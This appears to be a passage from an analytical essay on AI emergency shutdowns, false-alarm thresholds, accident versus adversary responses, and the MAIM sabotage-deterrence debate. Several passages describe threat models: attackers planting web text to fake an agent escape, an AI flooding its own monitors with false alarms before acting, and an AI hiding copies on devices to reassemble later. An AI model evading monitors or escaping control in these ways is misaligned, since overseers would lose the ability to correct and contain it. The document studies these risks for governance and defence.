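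Making pauses less disruptive would help more than urging engineers to obey them. If a run can resume within minutes, an engineer loses little by obeying and has less reason to disable the rule. Gruetzemacher wants automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, and suggests bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers look for the fault. After the false alarms of June 1980, the Air Force dealt with a similar problem by telling duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensor reports before making bomber crews start their engines. This kept the precaution but made needless alerts rarer.

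### Alarms set off on purpose

A country that tricked the United States into launching on warning would normally be the target of the American missiles. Someone who tricks a company into pausing its AI system risks much less. An attacker might plant text on a website that makes an agent's behaviour look like an escape attempt, and then demand money to stop. A competitor might plant similar text the week before a product launch.

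An attacker can also choose the worst moment for a false alarm. Someone planning another attack like the one on Hugging Face could first trigger a false alarm that shuts down the AI model the defenders would use to investigate. That shutdown would do far more harm than an average pause, so a shutdown threshold based on the average harm would be too low.

Another attacker might want the staff to stop responding. If 0.1 percent of alarms are real and someone increases the number of false alarms tenfold, the share of real alarms falls to about 0.01 percent, which is the threshold for pausing a training run. The company would then have less reason to respond to each alarm, even though the danger had not changed. An AI system that understood the rule could in principle trigger false alarms in its own monitors before trying anything serious.

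These problems are worse for a model open to the public than for a training run, because strangers can send the model messages at any time. An automatic pause is therefore safer inside the company. For a public model, the rule could first cut off one customer or one tool, and stop everything only on evidence that an outsider would find hard to fake.

Keeping the exact triggers secret would also help. Unlike a threat of retaliation, a pause works whether or not anyone expected it. Gruetzemacher hopes, however, that strong containment measures would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, which would require the system to know about them. A company could announce that it will pause its systems without revealing which words or network connections set off the alarm. Independent auditors would still need to see the details.

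### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to two kinds of emergency. He calls a loss of control *accidental* when it arises from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them. For instance, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money too quickly for anyone to intervene, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. He calls a loss of control *adversarial* when an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it.

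For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. Disconnecting the systems usually ends the problem, because nothing is trying to reconnect them.

An adversary will try to restore whatever has been shut down, so Gruetzemacher wants people to authorize each step against an adversary, with more senior officials approving the more drastic steps. He also wants each measure kept in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He gives the example of an AI system that has hidden pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices. A small program could follow the news and reassemble the system once governments began to relax their restrictions.

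| Severity | Accident: circuit-breakers | Adversary: authorized escalation |
|---|---|---|
| No significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it |
| Significant limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, an international response |
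| Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

He thinks automatic measures are generally unsuitable at the highest level, because a false alarm would do so much harm. That agrees with the thresholds calculated above.

The scheme's weakness is that someone has to know which kind of emergency is happening. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell the kinds apart, and says that complex systems can look adversarial when no system intends anything. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents probing a network and decided that the agents were only doing what the test required. To use a scheme that sorts emergencies by the system's intentions, the staff would first have had to settle what the agents intended.

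It would be safer to choose the first response by how much harm it could do and whether it can be undone. Automatic equipment could isolate a single system whether the cause was an accident or an adversary, and people could work out which it was afterwards. Officials would have to authorize any response that might hurt the public, regardless of the cause. This adapts Gruetzemacher's proposal, which lists automatic kill switches only for accidents.

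### No time to ask

A fast adversary might escape while officials were still joining the call. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has broken out but still depends on computers that people can identify. Once it has copies elsewhere, switching off those computers no longer works. Officials would have to decide within that period, and its length is unknown.

Automatically isolating the system answers much of this objection. If isolation works, it contains the system while officials decide what else to do, but if it fails, the only measure left may be much more harmful. Gruetzemacher allows for automatic measures with "extreme thresholds" in such cases. He also suggests that operators might need instructions to shut down critical infrastructure by default if they cannot reach the people in charge.

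That is predelegation after a loss of contact. Its weakness, as Admiral Felt's radio trouble illustrated, is that communications also fail for ordinary reasons. In an AI emergency, the response itself could also cut communications. If one region shut down its networks to contain a runaway system, operators in the next region could lose contact with the capital, conclude that the condition in their instructions was met, and shut down too, cutting off still more operators. Eisenhower eventually required proof of a nuclear attack as well as a loss of contact, and Perimeter's crew reportedly needed signs of explosions. Operators of a power grid should likewise need direct evidence of the AI emergency.

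Automatic equipment would have to be extremely reliable to make such a decision. If an emergency that requires cutting off power or networks across a country has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the equipment would have to misfire less than once in a thousand years to meet the 50 percent threshold for doing so. Engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a false trigger to show that with 95 percent confidence. They could run thousands of copies at once, but a flaw shared by all of them would invalidate the test.

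For measures of this size, it is better to give authority in advance to a few named people. They would need to know which systems they may shut down, on what evidence, for how long, and whether they may pass the authority on. Often nobody has even decided who may order a stop. According to the Financial Express, Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents in a September 2026 paper and found no usable way to stop the system in about 80 percent of them. In four out of five of those cases, what was missing was legal rather than technical. That share depends on how Perez classified the incidents, but it suggests that settling legal authority could help more than building faster switches.

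### Attacking a rival's project

A government might also want to stop another country's AI system. This is the AI decision most like launch on warning. Leaders would take an irreversible step on uncertain evidence about an opponent because they feared that waiting would leave them unable to respond.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments will think this way about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A country that had it alone might be able to dominate every other country. If that country lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would fear both outcomes and sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since each side could expect this, neither would dare to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured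 destruction of the Cold War.

The attacks would escalate in stages, from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these stages to each other in advance, and to agree on inspections and perhaps joint off-switches. They expect the threat of sabotage to arise whether or not anyone endorses it, and they hope to make it less dangerous.

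Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM differs fundamentally from nuclear deterrence because it threatens to attack first instead of retaliating. That makes it harder to justify than launch on warning, in which the enemy is believed to have fired already. But an attack on a data centre might prevent the harm, which a launch on warning cannot do.

The threshold depends heavily on whether sabotage would work. Suppose that starting a war by mistake would be as bad as falling under a rival's domination. A strike that was certain to prevent domination would then have a threshold of 50 percent. If a strike prevented domination only one time in ten, its threshold would be about 91 percent, close to that for missiles. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, argues that sabotage would probably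 only delay a project, since developers can go back to a saved copy and use other computers. MIRI also reports that in exercises the two sides often sabotaged each other and both kept making progress. Quiet interference with a training run would need less certainty than a strike, because a mistake is less likely to start a war.

The warning would also be poor. A missile launch is a distinct event, but an AI project advances by small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would decide that the United States had gone too far. A government could hide its data centres, and even a rival that watched them closely could misjudge what the models inside can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the plan for getting them circular,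 because a country is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line does not have to be precise to deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested them. They also name one fairly clear line, which is using many AI systems to develop the next generation of AI without people. They say that by most projections such a project would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and respond. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks.

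Neither estimate strongly supports a fixed rule to attack. If leaders have months, they can check the evidence, protest, negotiate and try lesser measures first. If they have only days, a prepared strike might seem necessary, but intelligence agencies would have the least time to find out what was happening.

Even if MAIM's threat of sabotage succeeded, it might leave both countries nervous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, because peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM would make attacking first the normal policy. In an earlier critique, he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States has said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might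 prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of sabotaging American AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers threats of sabotage a possible default, but says such threats would be stable only if each side could see and damage the other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a game-theory model of the United States and China, in which both choose sabotage even though both would grow faster by cooperating. Allowing preemptive strikes made the situation less stable. The model supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other, but it does not show that announcing the threat would make them safer.

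Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence than Mazarr is, and think carefully designed threats might discourage a race. But they warn that if defences against cyber sabotage improved, the threat would depend on missiles and become dangerously unstable. States could lose the safer options for escalation just as the AI projects became more alarming.

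The alternative is to ride out a rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to spread out and protect their own. These measures would reduce the loss from waiting, as missile submarines do, and so raise the threshold for an attack.

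A country that plans to ride out a rival's success assumes that the success would not be immediately decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might let a country disarm its opponents before they could respond. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives two reasons to doubt this: governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and dozens of warheads would probably survive even an ingenious attack. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven. If IAPS and Mazarr are right, a country that fell behind could still retaliate and would have little reason to strike first.

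The ability to retaliate does not protect a country if its rival has lost control of its AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk of catastrophe from the first atomic test. A government that applied such a limit to its own AI project would stop on very slight evidence of danger, because stopping does little harm by comparison. The same evidence would not justify bombing a rival's project, because that could start a war. Warning the rival would be a much better first step, since its engineers are the most likely to know how to shut the system down.
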